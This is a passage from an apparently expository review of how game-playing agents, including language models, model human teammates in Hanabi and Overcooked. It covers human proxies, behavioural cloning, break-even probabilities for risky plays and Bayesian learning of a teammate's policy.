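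Markus Eger, Chris Martens and Marcela Alfaro Córdoba wrote their model of people by hand for the program in *An Intentional AI for Hanabi*. They started from the philosopher H. P. Grice's 1975 argument that people in conversation expect each other to follow certain maxims, such as being relevant and being clear. Eger and colleagues reason that a relevant hint in Hanabi is about a card the receiver can act on, and a clear hint is about only the cards it points to.

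This gives a simple model of a person who has just received a hint. If a card the hint points to could be playable, as far as the person knows, they will play it. If it can't be playable but could be expendable, meaning another copy is still in the deck or in a hand, they will discard it. Otherwise they will keep it, along with every card the hint didn't point to.

The program uses this model to choose its own hints:

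1. It decides what it wants the person to do with each of their cards. They should play a playable card, discard a useless one and keep an irreplaceable one. They may discard an expendable one.
2. For each colour and number it could name, it works out what the person would then know about their hand. This is the observation simulation.
3. It applies the model to that knowledge and gets a predicted action for each card. This is the behaviour simulation.
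4. It compares the predictions with what it wants. If the person would play a card they shouldn't, or discard one they should play or keep, it rejects the hint. Otherwise the hint earns 3 points for each correct play, 2 for each useless card discarded and 1 for each expendable card discarded.

The program gives the hint with the highest total, or discards a card if no hint scores above zero.

Suppose the red and green stacks stand at 1, the other stacks are empty, and nobody has discarded anything. The person holds a red 2, a red 5, a white 3, a blue 4 and a green 1, and knows nothing about them. These are some of the hints the program would consider:

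| Hint | Cards it points to | Predicted action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" | Red 2, red 5 | Play both | Reject: the red 5 would fail |
| "2" | Red 2 | Play | 3 points |
| "1" | Green 1 | Play | Reject: the green 1 would fail |
| "3" | White 3 | Discard | 1 point |
| "5" | Red 5 | Keep | 0 points |

None of the other hints scores more than 1, so the program says "2". Under Osawa's 2015 rules, "red" would have been just as acceptable, because those rules require only that the hint be about a playable card. The model also has a gap, because a correct "keep" scores nothing in the table. The program therefore never uses a token just to save a 5, although people often do.

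Eger and colleagues built two versions. The *intentional* version chooses hints this way but, like Osawa's deterministic program, plays only cards that are certain to be playable, so it predicts that a person will act on less evidence than it requires itself. The *full* version also follows the model when it receives a hint, playing any hinted card that could be playable. The agent and its modeled teammate then follow the same rule again, but the agent is now copying the modeled person, whereas Osawa's program assumed that the person copied the agent.

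In the simulated games described earlier, two copies of the full version easily outscored two copies of Osawa's deterministic program. Two copies of the intentional version averaged only 12.6 points, slightly less than Osawa's pair, because each copy gave hints that the other was too cautious to act on.

The ranking changed when people played. Eger and colleagues recruited 224 players, mostly through board-game forums and social media, and randomly assigned each a program for their first game: 79 got the deterministic version, 73 the intentional one and 72 the full one. Players scored higher with the intentional version than with either the deterministic one (p < 0.0001) or the full one (p = 0.03). The full version's lead over the deterministic one fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). Some players did very well with the full version, but many did badly.

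The version that scored lowest with its own copy scored highest with strangers. The full version differs from it only in how it interprets the person's hints, which seems to be the riskier use of the model. The program plays the wrong card if it misjudges why a person gave a hint, whereas a person can still use their own judgement if the program misjudges how they will read one. In the earlier example with the hand of five 5s, the full version would have made the same mistake as Osawa's program, because a card known only to be green could have been the green 3.

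Players could continue after the first game, with a program randomly assigned each time. Over all 1,211 games, the full version did better than the deterministic program (p < 0.0001) and no longer differed significantly from the intentional one. Eger and colleagues suggest that players had come to expect purposeful hints. This is plausible, but the keenest players contributed the most games to this comparison.

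Eger and colleagues did not test their model of people against an agent that uses itself as the model, which is the comparison that matters most here. They thought self-estimation would be too slow for live play because it lists every possible hand. Their baseline was instead Osawa's deterministic program, which doesn't simulate its partner at all, so they showed only that a model of people beats having no model.

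### Learning the model from recorded games

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison in a different game. In its simplified version of the video game Overcooked, two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points. Both players see the whole kitchen, so neither has to infer hidden facts. The agent needs a model of its partner only to predict the partner's next action, such as which pot they will fill.

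The researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 usable games for each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate model on each half to predict the actions people took, a method called behavioural cloning. One model served as a training partner, and the other served as a human proxy, which stood in for a person in tests.

The study compared three learning agents. The first trained in self-play. The second trained with a population of other learning agents, which should have prepared it for more varied partners. The third began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the clone.

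With the human proxy, the first two agents scored far less than with their own copies, and they struggled to match even the clone, which only imitates people. The agent trained with the clone did much better. It still scored lower than an agent trained with the proxy itself, because the proxy, also a clone, differs from the one it trained with.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online, and each person played in all five kitchens with one agent. The clone-trained agent scored higher than both other agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Overall, it scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). These p-values are probably a little too low, because the analysis counted each kitchen as a separate observation even though the same people played in all five.

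In the same study, Carroll and colleagues measured how well each agent's policy predicted what the people in the experiment had done. The self-play and population-trained policies predicted people poorly, and the clones did much better. An agent that expected these people to act as it would was therefore using a bad model, and this was visible in the self-play agent's behaviour. In one kitchen, it used only the top pot, and stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it expected everyone to walk in the same direction and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

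The clone may have helped simply because it was erratic, which exposed the agent to more situations in practice. If so, it could have helped even if it were nothing like a person. Carroll and colleagues think this unlikely, because the population-trained agent also had varied partners and failed in the same ways, but they concede that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss. Their results for individual kitchens give some support to the human model. The two kitchens where the clone was a very poor model of people were among those where training with it helped less, which we would not expect if all erratic partners were equally useful.

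A flawed human model can also do harm. One planner calculated its best moves assuming its partner would act like the first clone. When it was paired with the second clone, which differed only in having learned from the other half of the recordings, the two got stuck in loops.

People make up for some of an agent's faults. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always took the same route to deliver soup, even when someone stood in the way, and people learned to keep out of its path. The clones couldn't learn this. Carroll and colleagues suspect that people's ability to adapt is why the clone-trained agent's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation.

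People sometimes differ from agents in their preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup, in a kitchen where tomato soup takes many extra moves. An agent trained with varied, high-scoring partners disrupted this plan because none of those partners had made tomato soup. An agent that assumes its partner is trying to get the highest score, with occasional slips, would mispredict this person throughout the game.

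### Improving a clone without losing the resemblance

A clone can only be as representative as its data. In 2021 Kantack cloned only his own play, which gives a model of one person. A clone of many people has a different weakness, since it learns a blend of strong and weak players.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) notes that clones often play worse than the average of the people they imitate. An agent that trains with a clone will learn to work with this weaker partner. It may also find odd moves that make the clone play better but would confuse a person.

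Their solution is to let search improve the clone's play while holding it close to what people do. The improved player chooses an action *a* with probability

P(*a*) ∝ π_clone(*a*) × exp[*Q*(*a*) / λ]

where π_clone(*a*) is the probability the clone gives to the action, *Q*(*a*) is the score that search expects after it, and λ sets how closely the player sticks to the clone.

Suppose the clone gives one hint a probability of 70% and another 1%, and search estimates that the rare hint will earn half a point more. If λ is 1, the player prefers the common hint by about 42 to 1. If λ is 0.1, it prefers the rare one by about 2 to 1. With a high λ, search decides between moves that people are about equally likely to make, and it overrides human habit only when the expected gain in score is large.

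Hu and colleagues apply this idea three times. First, they generate games with different values of λ and use them to train a new human model that can imitate players of different strengths. Their plain clone averaged 19.72 in Hanabi when paired with a copy of itself, while the new model averaged 21.81 at λ = 10 and 22.66 at λ = 1. Next, they train an agent to play with this model and to favor moves to which the clone gives high probability. Finally, the agent searches during the game while staying close to what it learned, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar positions.

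The method also makes an unexpected move less likely to rule out the agent's real hand permanently, as can happen in the search method of Lerer and colleagues. Hu and colleagues instead train a neural network to estimate the hidden cards from the course of the game, and such a network can often still give sensible estimates after an unexpected move.

The agent played with people in two large experiments. In one, it did better than human experts at playing with a varied group of strangers, without any warm-up games. In the other, experts played repeatedly with this agent and with one trained on a plain clone, and they did better with this one. Both experiments tested the whole method, so they don't show how much the better human model contributed on its own.

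### Human proxies for Hanabi

Experiments with people are expensive, and other researchers can't repeat them exactly. Tin Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* around human proxies that anyone can use to test an agent. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and released 3,079 of them. They keep the other games and the proxies private so that nobody can tailor an agent to them. Entrants register and get a single run of 1,000 games over the internet.

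Dizdarević and colleagues first trained clones on the large collection. Each clone is a neural network that takes one player's view of the game so far and gives a probability for every action. These clones were unreliable, especially with three players. When playing with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% and 18% of two-player games and in 76% and 66% of three-player games.

The researchers then improved each clone through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The training minimises

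*L*(θ) = (1 − λ) × *L*_RL(θ) + λ × *D*(π_clone ‖ π_θ)

where *L*_RL is the usual loss for reinforcement learning, which falls as the player learns to score more, π_θ is the proxy's policy, and *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence introduced earlier. Here λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The researchers used 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies, and 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones.

The order of the two policies inside *D* matters. Suppose the clone takes some action 60% of the time and the proxy cuts this to 1%, leaving the proportions among the other actions unchanged. The divergence is then 2.09. If the proxy instead raises an action from 1% to 60%, the divergence is 0.86. The penalty is therefore larger for making a common human action rare than for the reverse.

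The second stage made the proxies much steadier but slightly less human-like. The two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97 when paired with copies of themselves, 3 and 4 points more than their clones, and scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. In games not used to train the clones, each proxy's top choice matched the person's move 63% of the time, down from 66% and 71% for the clones. When a hint token was available, the proxies still gave hints about as often as people did, on 45% and 48% of turns compared with 47% in the human games.

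To check the penalty's effect, Dizdarević and colleagues trained a three-player agent from the same clone without the penalty. Teams of two proxies and the plain clone scored 18.92 on average, while teams of two proxies and the agent trained without the penalty scored 6.93. That agent's training had not converged, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its play had clearly moved away from the human conventions it started with.

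The table gives the average scores the first entrants got when playing with the proxies. The last column covers two-player games and shows how badly each agent's own policy predicted the moves in a set of human games, so lower is better. Entrants that used human data had only the small released collection, except in the last two rows.

| Agent | Two players | Three players | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
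| Off-belief learning (no human data) | 21.04 | – | 1.33 |
| Trained with a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 11.55 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved under the penalty | 12.76 | 14.03 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 | – |
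| Plain clone | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Trained with a clone of the full collection | 22.59 | 18.80 | 5.00 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 20.86 | 0.54 |

In two-player games, training with a clone beat self-play by more than 9 points, which extends the Overcooked result to a game with hidden cards. Using a clone trained on the full collection added another 3 points in two-player games and 7 in three-player games. But among the entrants limited to the small collection, the best agent used no human data, so an agent can become a good partner for human proxies without copying people.

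The prediction column shows how wrong each agent would be if it expected people to follow its own policy. This is the closest thing in Hanabi to a direct test of the same-algorithm assumption on real human moves. The self-play agent does worst, as expected, but the agent trained with a clone is almost as bad, even though it plays well with the proxies. Its preferred move matched the person's only 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the plain clone. Part of its high loss probably comes from overconfidence, since this measure heavily penalizes a policy that gives almost no probability to what the person did. An agent can be a good partner for people without playing as they do, so even after learning to cooperate with them, it shouldn't use its own policy to interpret their moves.

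### Unfamiliar situations, one community and no people

Of the entrants limited to the small collection, the plain clone predicted people best but scored lowest. A clone learns from positions that people reached. When it makes a move that people wouldn't, it reaches a position for which it has few or no examples, so its next move is likely to be worse.

Hanabi's scoring magnifies this. In a typical two-player game, each player has about 33 turns. Suppose, for illustration, that only the clone makes mistakes. If it played a wrong card on 5% of its turns, it would reach the third mistake in 23% of games, and at 10% it would do so in 65%. A clone that is right on nearly every turn can therefore still be a poor teammate, and its low score doesn't mean that it predicts a person's next move badly. Its errors matter more to an agent that uses it to simulate many turns ahead.

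The proxies also come from a single community. All the recorded games follow the H-Group conventions, a published system that players on hanab.live learn. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that players mix and adapt the system's many techniques, so the data contain many styles. But the data still leave out people who have never heard of the conventions, like the twelve beginners in Osawa's experiment.

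The recorded players also did very well, averaging 23.09 points in the two-player games. The lowest score was 1, so games that ended in a third mistake and a zero seem to be missing. An agent that does well with these proxies has therefore shown only that it suits experienced players in games that didn't end that way.

We also don't know how closely the proxies resemble people when their partner is a stranger. Dizdarević and colleagues point out that a proxy takes the whole history of the game into account, so it can react when a partner doesn't follow the conventions. But it learned from games in which both players followed them, and then from games with a copy of itself. A person with an unfamiliar partner may start to experiment, give simpler hints or stop trusting the partner's hints, and the proxy has had little chance to learn any of this. The researchers say the ultimate check would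 be games between the proxies and people, which they leave for future work.

Tests with proxies may also favour agents that trained with clones, because an agent trained with a clone of the full collection has practised with a partner much like the proxy. Carroll and colleagues made the same point about their own simulation, where the training clone was almost certainly more like the proxy than like a real person.

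Even a perfect human proxy would predict only an agent's score with people, which is weakly related to how they rate it. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, asked 241 people to play four games of Hanabi with each of two programs, from a set of eight, and rate them as teammates. A person's average score with a program correlated with their rating of it at 0.35, or 0.20 when the program that moved at random was excluded. The 0.20 correlation means that score accounts for about 4% of the variation in ratings. A smaller 2021 study by Siu and others also found that people don't necessarily prefer the agent they score higher with.

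A program's score with unrelated programs was no better at predicting how people rated it. With the random program excluded, the correlation between the two was 0.05, which was not significant. Two agents trained to cope with unfamiliar partners, one of them an Other-Play agent, scored best with other programs, but people gave them low ratings. Agents trained with off-belief learning were among the highest rated.

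People seemed to react strongly to moves that looked senseless. They could press a button to mark a move as questionable, and 43% of the presses after a program played a card were for cards that the program's information already showed would fail. Siu and colleagues estimate that people's ratings fall by 9 points out of 35 for each extra percentage point of turns on which a program discards a card that its information shows is playable. That estimate goes beyond most of the data, since only the random program did this on more than 0.5% of turns. The comparisons between measures are also less reliable than 241 participants would suggest, because most measures have only one value for each of the eight programs.

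None of the eight agents imitated people. Siu and colleagues wanted to include agents that did, among them the one by Hu and colleagues, but the developers had not released them. It is therefore still unknown whether people prefer a teammate that plays as they do or one that plays differently but can predict how they play.

### Language models as teammates

Large language models learn from human writing, so they might predict people without any recorded games. In the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, the language model DeepSeek-R1 played with the proxies without any training for Hanabi. In two-player games, its average score rose from 5.43 to 9.91 when Dizdarević and colleagues added a description of the H-Group conventions to its instructions, though at least half of its games still ended with zero. In three-player games, it averaged over 14 with or without the description, slightly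 more than any other agent limited to the small collection. It played only 100 games in each test, so these averages could easily be off by a point or two. Its three-player lead may be due to chance, but its two-player gain is too large for that. A language model can evidently use a written description of how its partner plays, which a self-play agent can't.

Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 language models in teams of two to five copies of the same model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points. These scores aren't directly comparable to DeepSeek-R1's results in the challenge, because teams in this study kept their points after the third mistake.

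Observation simulation is mostly routine for an ordinary Hanabi program, but it was hard for these models. In one version of the test, the game software listed what each player could know about their own cards. In another, the models had to work this out themselves and keep notes from turn to turn. Four of the strongest models scored lower in the second version. OpenAI's o3 lost about 1.2 points, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost about 3.7. A model that loses track of what its partner knows will misread the partner's moves, even if its account of how people choose moves is accurate.

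Language models may depend less than self-play agents on private conventions. Ramesh and colleagues replaced one player in a team of o4-mini copies with the stronger Grok-3-mini, and the mixed team scored between a team of only o4-mini and a team of only Grok-3-mini. Agents from separate self-play runs, by contrast, often score far worse together than either does with a copy of itself. Language models from different companies may share conventions because they were trained on similar text, but the researchers tested only one pair. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to those of current models.

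Several recent systems for Overcooked simulate the teammate's behaviour as an explicit step. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) includes a prompt for the language model to infer the teammate's intent from their position, what they are holding and what is nearby. *NestRL* (2026) divides play into rounds of several episodes. Its language model receives a summary of the earlier episodes in the current round and predicts the partner's intention before planning. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a language model writes one set of rules to predict the partner's behaviour and another to choose the agent's actions.

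A model told to predict its partner may draw on what it has learned about how people decide, or it may work out what it would do itself and assume the partner will do the same, much as Osawa's program does.

Some evidence of projection comes from outside cooperative games. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate over five issues, each model with a private table showing how much it valued every outcome. They then gave the finished transcripts to a model that had not taken part and asked it to name one negotiator's top priority. This model had its own value table, and the researchers changed only that table, keeping the transcripts the same. It named the right priority 66.6% of the time when its values matched the negotiator's and 51.6% of the time when they were reversed.

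The reader was apparently filling gaps in the evidence with its own preferences. Like Osawa's program, it seemed better at understanding the other party when that party happened to resemble it. But the negotiators were language models too, not people. The risk also differs in Hanabi, where an agent already shares its partner's goal but may project its own way of choosing moves onto the partner.

*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reviews comparisons between language models and people in economic games. Models cooperated more than people in the prisoner's dilemma and did worse than people in coordination games. In one study it covers, models with stronger reasoning made choices closer to those game theory recommends, but not closer to the average person's. If this holds more widely, a model that predicts people by working out what it would do itself could get worse at predicting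 them as its reasoning improves. This is only a possibility, because the review relied largely on abstracts and could seldom compare effect sizes.

No one seems to have tested whether a language model predicts a human teammate in a cooperative game by assuming the person would play as it does. A researcher could stop recorded human games partway through, ask the model to predict the person's next move, and separately ask what it would play in that position. If its wrong predictions tended to match its own choices, it would be using its own play to predict the person's. Dizdarević and colleagues already have suitable games and a prediction task, but they have not yet run DeepSeek-R1 on that task.

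## When simulating a teammate can be relied on

An agent that is about to play a card because of a simulation needs to know beforehand whether to trust it. The selection of successful games in *Emergence of Cooperative Impression With Self-Estimation* is no help, because nobody could make it until the cards were on the table. An agent, or its designer, can check these six conditions earlier:

| Condition | Test | A case where it fails |
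|---|---|---|
| The agent can rebuild what the teammate saw and knew | List everything the teammate's choice depends on, and check that the agent can supply it | The person has forgotten a hint |
| The model predicts the teammate's past actions well | Score its predictions against those of a simple baseline | It predicts routine plays well but hints badly |
| The action is much likelier under one hand than another | Calculate the ratio, then again with the smaller probability raised | The teammate had nothing useful to do and hinted at random |
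| The model gives some probability to whatever the teammate does | Look for past actions that it treated as impossible | The person saves a 5, and the model has no rule for that |
| The teammate's policy is stable | Compare the model's recent errors with its earlier ones | A beginner learns during the game |
| A mistake is affordable | Compare the chance of success with the break-even point | The team has made two mistakes and a third means a score of zero |

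The last condition determines how strictly the agent has to apply the others.

### How sure the agent has to be

Compare playing a card with the best alternative, such as giving a hint. Suppose that a successful play would raise the team's expected final score by *G* points and a failed one would lower it by *L*. If the play succeeds with probability *p*, the expected change is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is positive when

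*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

In an invented position, the stacks hold 15 points and the team can expect to finish with 18 if the agent waits. A successful play would raise that to 19, so *G* is 1. The cost of failure depends on the mistakes so far and on the scoring rule:

| Mistakes so far | Expected score after a failed play | *L* | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 1 | 50% |
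| Two, team keeps its points | 15 | 3 | 75% |
| Two, official rule | 0 | 18 | 94.7% |

Some handwritten programs roughly follow the same logic. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes one called Piers, which plays a card with at least a 60% chance of fitting if the team can survive another mistake, and otherwise plays only cards that are certain to fit. A threshold of 60% is right if a failed play loses one and a half times as much as a successful one gains. Once the deck is empty, Piers plays the card most likely to fit, however low the chance, provided that a mistake would not end the game. A failed play loses almost nothing by then, so the break-even probability is close to zero.

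The same modelling error can be harmless in one position and very harmful in another. In the earlier example with a prior of 0.3, the agent was certain that a card was playable when the true chance was 56%. Playing that card gains about 0.1 points on average in the first row of the table and loses about 7.3 in the last. A designer could add a safety margin to the break-even probability, but in the last row that probability is already too close to 100% to leave much room. If the agent's estimates can be 10 percentage points too high, even an estimate of 100% doesn't justify playing the card there.

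### What the acceptance factor measures

Osawa's program accepts an identity for a card if that identity appears in the surviving hands at least *k* times as often as the next most common one. If only two candidates remain, the accepted identity's share of the hands is at least *k* / (*k* + 1), which is 64% for *k* = 1.8 and 71% for *k* = 2.5.

With more candidates, the guaranteed share is smaller. If there are *m* of them and all the others are as common as the runner-up, it falls to *k* / (*k* + *m* − 1):

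| Candidates | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 71% |
| 3 | 47% | 56% |
| 5 | 31% | 38% |

The program can thus accept an identity that is wrong in most of its surviving hands. It can also reject a good play. Suppose a card is a red 2 in 45% of the surviving hands, a blue 2 in another 45% and a green 2 in the remaining 10%, and only the red 2 and the blue 2 are playable. The card is 90% likely to be playable, but the program accepts neither identity because the two are tied.

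Even the 64% describes only the model. It is the share of hands with that identity among those for which the *simulated* partner would have done what the real partner did. If the real partner chooses actions differently from the simulated one, the program is counting the wrong hands, and a large majority among them does not show that the estimate is right. The experiment with beginners confirms this, since the same factor of 1.8 let through far more wrong estimates with people than with copies of the program.

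To find out how accurate the estimates are, a designer has to compare them with the real cards, usually by taking all the estimates to which the program gave about the same probability, for example 70%, and counting how many were right. With 100 such estimates, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. The program made 5.6 estimates per game with people, so collecting 100 takes about 18 games even if they all fall in the same range. A designer can do this before releasing the program, but an agent in its first game with a stranger can't, so it relies on the stranger being similar to the people in the designer's records.

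### Errors about what the teammate knows

Simulating what a teammate observes is the easier half of simulating a teammate in Hanabi, but mistakes in it make play much worse. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (Goodman, 2019) shows how much worse, using a program that chooses moves by simulating many possible continuations of the game.

At the start of each continuation, the ordinary form of this search deals the program a possible hand but leaves the teammates their real cards, which the program can see. Suppose a teammate holds a playable red 2 and has had no hints about it. Playing that card succeeds in every imagined game, so the search predicts that the teammate will play it, even though only the program knows what the card is. A hint about the red 2 then appears to waste a token.

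Whenever a teammate is about to move in an imagined game, Goodman's correction replaces their cards with a random hand that fits the hints they have received. An uninformed teammate then often plays the wrong card, so hints become worth giving.

Goodman tested both forms in four-player games between copies of the same agent, with the search limited to moves suggested by nine simple rules. With a tenth of a second per move, the ordinary search averaged 9.49 points and the corrected one 17.43. With three seconds, the averages were 10.67 and 18.14. In an earlier test without the nine rules, the ordinary search scored about 3.9 points however much time it had, so extra computation did not make up for its false assumptions about what a teammate knows.

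Goodman points out that the correction makes some of the continuations impossible, because an imagined teammate may play a yellow 5 that the program can see elsewhere. The corrected search still did far better.

When the teammate is another program, one can check this condition by looking at the program's inputs. Walton-Rivers and colleagues left the hat-guessing program out of their tests because a copy of it would need every other player's cards as input, including the hand of the agent simulating it, which that agent cannot see. Osawa's method avoids this problem by running the simulation once for each hand the agent might hold, which takes much more computation.

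When the teammate is a person, a designer can keep the record of hints on the screen so that little depends on the person's memory. The person may still forget what the agent can't see, which is the other error described in the earlier sections.

### Scoring the model on past actions

The next check is whether the model would have predicted what the teammate has already done. A standard measure is the average log loss:

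Loss = −(1/*n*) × Σ log *q*(*a*ᵢ)

Here *q*(*a*ᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the teammate's *i*th action before it happened. A perfect forecaster scores zero, while a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 20 actions of two-player Hanabi scores log 20, or about 3.0.

Two agents in the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* predicted people worse than this. The self-play agent had a loss of 12.60, and the Other-Play agent had a loss of 7.81.

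A low average loss is not enough, though, because many turns are routine. A model can predict every obvious play and still be wrong about the hints from which the agent infers its cards. A more direct test uses the fact that cards come into view when someone plays or discards them. The agent can then look back and calculate, for each of the teammate's earlier actions,

Gain = log[P(real card, after the action) / P(real card, before the action)]

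If the average gain is negative, interpreting the teammate's actions has left the agent with worse beliefs than it would have had from literal information alone. In the example with the 0.3 prior, the average gain is +0.17 with the correct model and −0.13 with the agent's own rule plus 20% noise, even though the noisy model never rules anything out.

Neither test gives quick results. The teammate takes only about 33 actions in a full two-player game. If the model mispredicts a fifth of them, the margin of error on that rate is ±14 percentage points. One game is therefore enough to detect a very inaccurate model, but not to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

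### How strong the evidence from one action is

Even a good model is useful only when the teammate's action separates the hands the agent might hold. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a card is playable before the action and *p*\* the break-even probability. The action justifies playing the card if it is at least *R* times as likely when the card is playable as when it is not, where

*R* = [*p*\* / (1 − *p*\*)] × [(1 − *p*₀) / *p*₀]

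For a card with a 20% chance of being playable, the required ratio is 4 if the break-even probability is 50%, 12 if it is 75%, and 72 if the official rule puts the whole score at risk. If each of the model's two probabilities could be wrong by a factor of two, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of four, so the agent would need ratios of 16, 48 and 288 to be safe.

Large ratios are often the least trustworthy. Suppose the model assigns a hint a probability of 0.60 if the card is playable and 0.03 if it is not. The ratio is 20, which raises the chance that the card is playable from 20% to 83%. If the smaller figure should have been 0.12, the ratio drops to 5 and the chance to 56%. If instead the larger figure should have been 0.51, also an error of nine percentage points, the chance is still 81%.

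The apparent strength of the evidence from a teammate's action depends mostly on how low a probability the model assigns to that action under the alternative explanation, and an agent has the fewest observations of rare actions. A sensible check is to raise that probability to the rate at which the teammate has acted against the model's predictions so far, then recalculate. If the agent would no longer play the card, the original decision relied on a probability that had not been measured.

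### When the agent has the right model

Walton-Rivers and colleagues tested how much a correct model of the teammates helps by comparing two versions of a search program. When the ordinary version looked ahead, it considered every legal move its teammates could make. The predictor version ran a copy of each teammate's program and considered only the move the copy chose. The copies had different random seeds from the teammates, so they followed the same rules but could make different random choices.

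Each version played 11,200 games, in teams of two to five, with seven kinds of teammate. One deliberately bad kind hinted at random and would play a card that had only a 25% chance of fitting. An agent that knows this can give it enough information to prevent some of its worst plays.

| Games | Ordinary search | Search with copies of its teammates | Best of the other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.90 | 10.74 | 11.18 |
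| Two players | 4.80 | 8.36 | 11.91 |
| Three players | 5.44 | 12.14 | 11.76 |
| Four players | 6.24 | 11.43 | 10.91 |
| Five players | 7.14 | 11.02 | 10.29 |
| With the bad teammates | 1.80 | 4.82 | 3.26 |

The copies nearly doubled the average score, and the predictor improved most, proportionally, with the bad teammates. An agent that predicted its teammates by simulating itself would presumably have done poorly with them, since hardly any sensible program plays as they do.

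But in two-player games, several programs made up of simple rules beat the predictor. Walton-Rivers and colleagues blame how it looked ahead, using an exact copy of its teammates to predict their moves but choosing its own later moves at random. Half of the imagined moves in a two-player game are the program's own, compared with a fifth in a five-player game, and random moves soon end a game of Hanabi. An accurate model of the teammate therefore helps much less when the agent can't predict its own later moves.

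In the experiment, the predictor used the copies to predict its teammates' next moves, but not to infer its own cards from their past moves. It was also never tested with a wrong model. On wrong models, Walton-Rivers and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Barrett, Stone and Kraus of a pursuit game, in which agents work together to catch a target. A similar search did poorly in that game when its models did not represent the teammates' behaviour.

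### Choosing among several models

An agent that meets an unfamiliar teammate has no copy of that teammate's policy, but it can keep several models and work out which fits. Goodman's program did this in the mixed-team contest of the 2018 Hanabi competition, considering ten policies for each teammate. Eight came from the work of Walton-Rivers and colleagues, including a completely random policy and Osawa's deterministic one, and two from Goodman's own program.

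Goodman trained a small neural network on 1,000 games played by random mixtures of the ten policies. After each real move, the network estimated how likely each policy was to have produced it, and the program used Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for that teammate's policy. When the program looked ahead, it drew a policy for each teammate from those probabilities and used it to predict the teammate's moves. The network's inputs included the score and the number of mistakes so far, which partly reflect earlier moves, so the program may have counted some evidence more than once.

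Nine policies began with a log probability of −40, or about 4 in a billion billion each. Nearly all the remaining probability went to a policy from Goodman's own program that takes a hint about a single card as a request to play it. If every move were three times as likely under one of the nine as under this policy, that one would need 37 moves to catch up, which is more than a teammate usually makes in a two-player game.

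Goodman calls this choice rather arbitrary, but found that it gave better results than even odds, even when teammates were drawn evenly from the policies. This is a little surprising, because even odds were correct in that case. Possibly the program planned better when it assumed competent teammates than when it allowed for a random one. Goodman does not report how often the program identified a teammate correctly or how much this improved its score, so the result is better evidence for using a good default model than for learning a teammate's identity during a game.

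Goodman limited the effect of any single move to a factor of a million, so that wrongly treating a move as impossible could not permanently rule out the right policy.

### When learning a teammate's policy works

Goodman's update assumes that the teammate follows one of the ten policies. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives a general condition under which this kind of learning succeeds. Players begin an endlessly repeated game with beliefs about each other's strategies and update those beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others use, the players' predictions of future play eventually become accurate.

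Compatible means that the player does not rule out anything that can really happen. If P is the true probability of an event *E*, and B is the probability in the player's beliefs, then

P(*E*) > 0 implies B(*E*) > 0, for every event *E*

The simplest way to meet the condition is to include the teammate's real policy among the candidates with some starting probability *w* above zero. The agent then assigns every sequence of actions at least *w* times its true probability. The agent's total log loss therefore exceeds that of the correct model by at most log(1/*w*), however long they play.

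With ten equally likely candidates, this limit is log 10, or 2.3. Over 33 actions, that is 0.07 per action, so the agent would lose little by not knowing its teammate's policy at the start. With Goodman's uneven odds, the limit is 40 for a teammate who follows one of the nine unlikely policies. That is 1.2 per action, which guarantees very little within one game.

The condition covers long-run patterns as well as single actions, so giving every action some probability isn't enough to meet it. In the earlier example with a strict and a loose partner, the agent allowed for any finite series of hints but ruled out a long-run rate of 30%, which was the person's actual rate.

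An agent that starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely does much better. After 15 hints in 50 opportunities, its estimate is (15 + 1) / (50 + 2), or 31%. It also fails the condition, because it spreads its probability over a continuous range and so gives a rate of exactly 30% zero probability. Its predictions still become accurate, because it gives some probability to every range of rates around 30%, however narrow. Kalai and Lehrer's condition is therefore sufficient for learning but not necessary.

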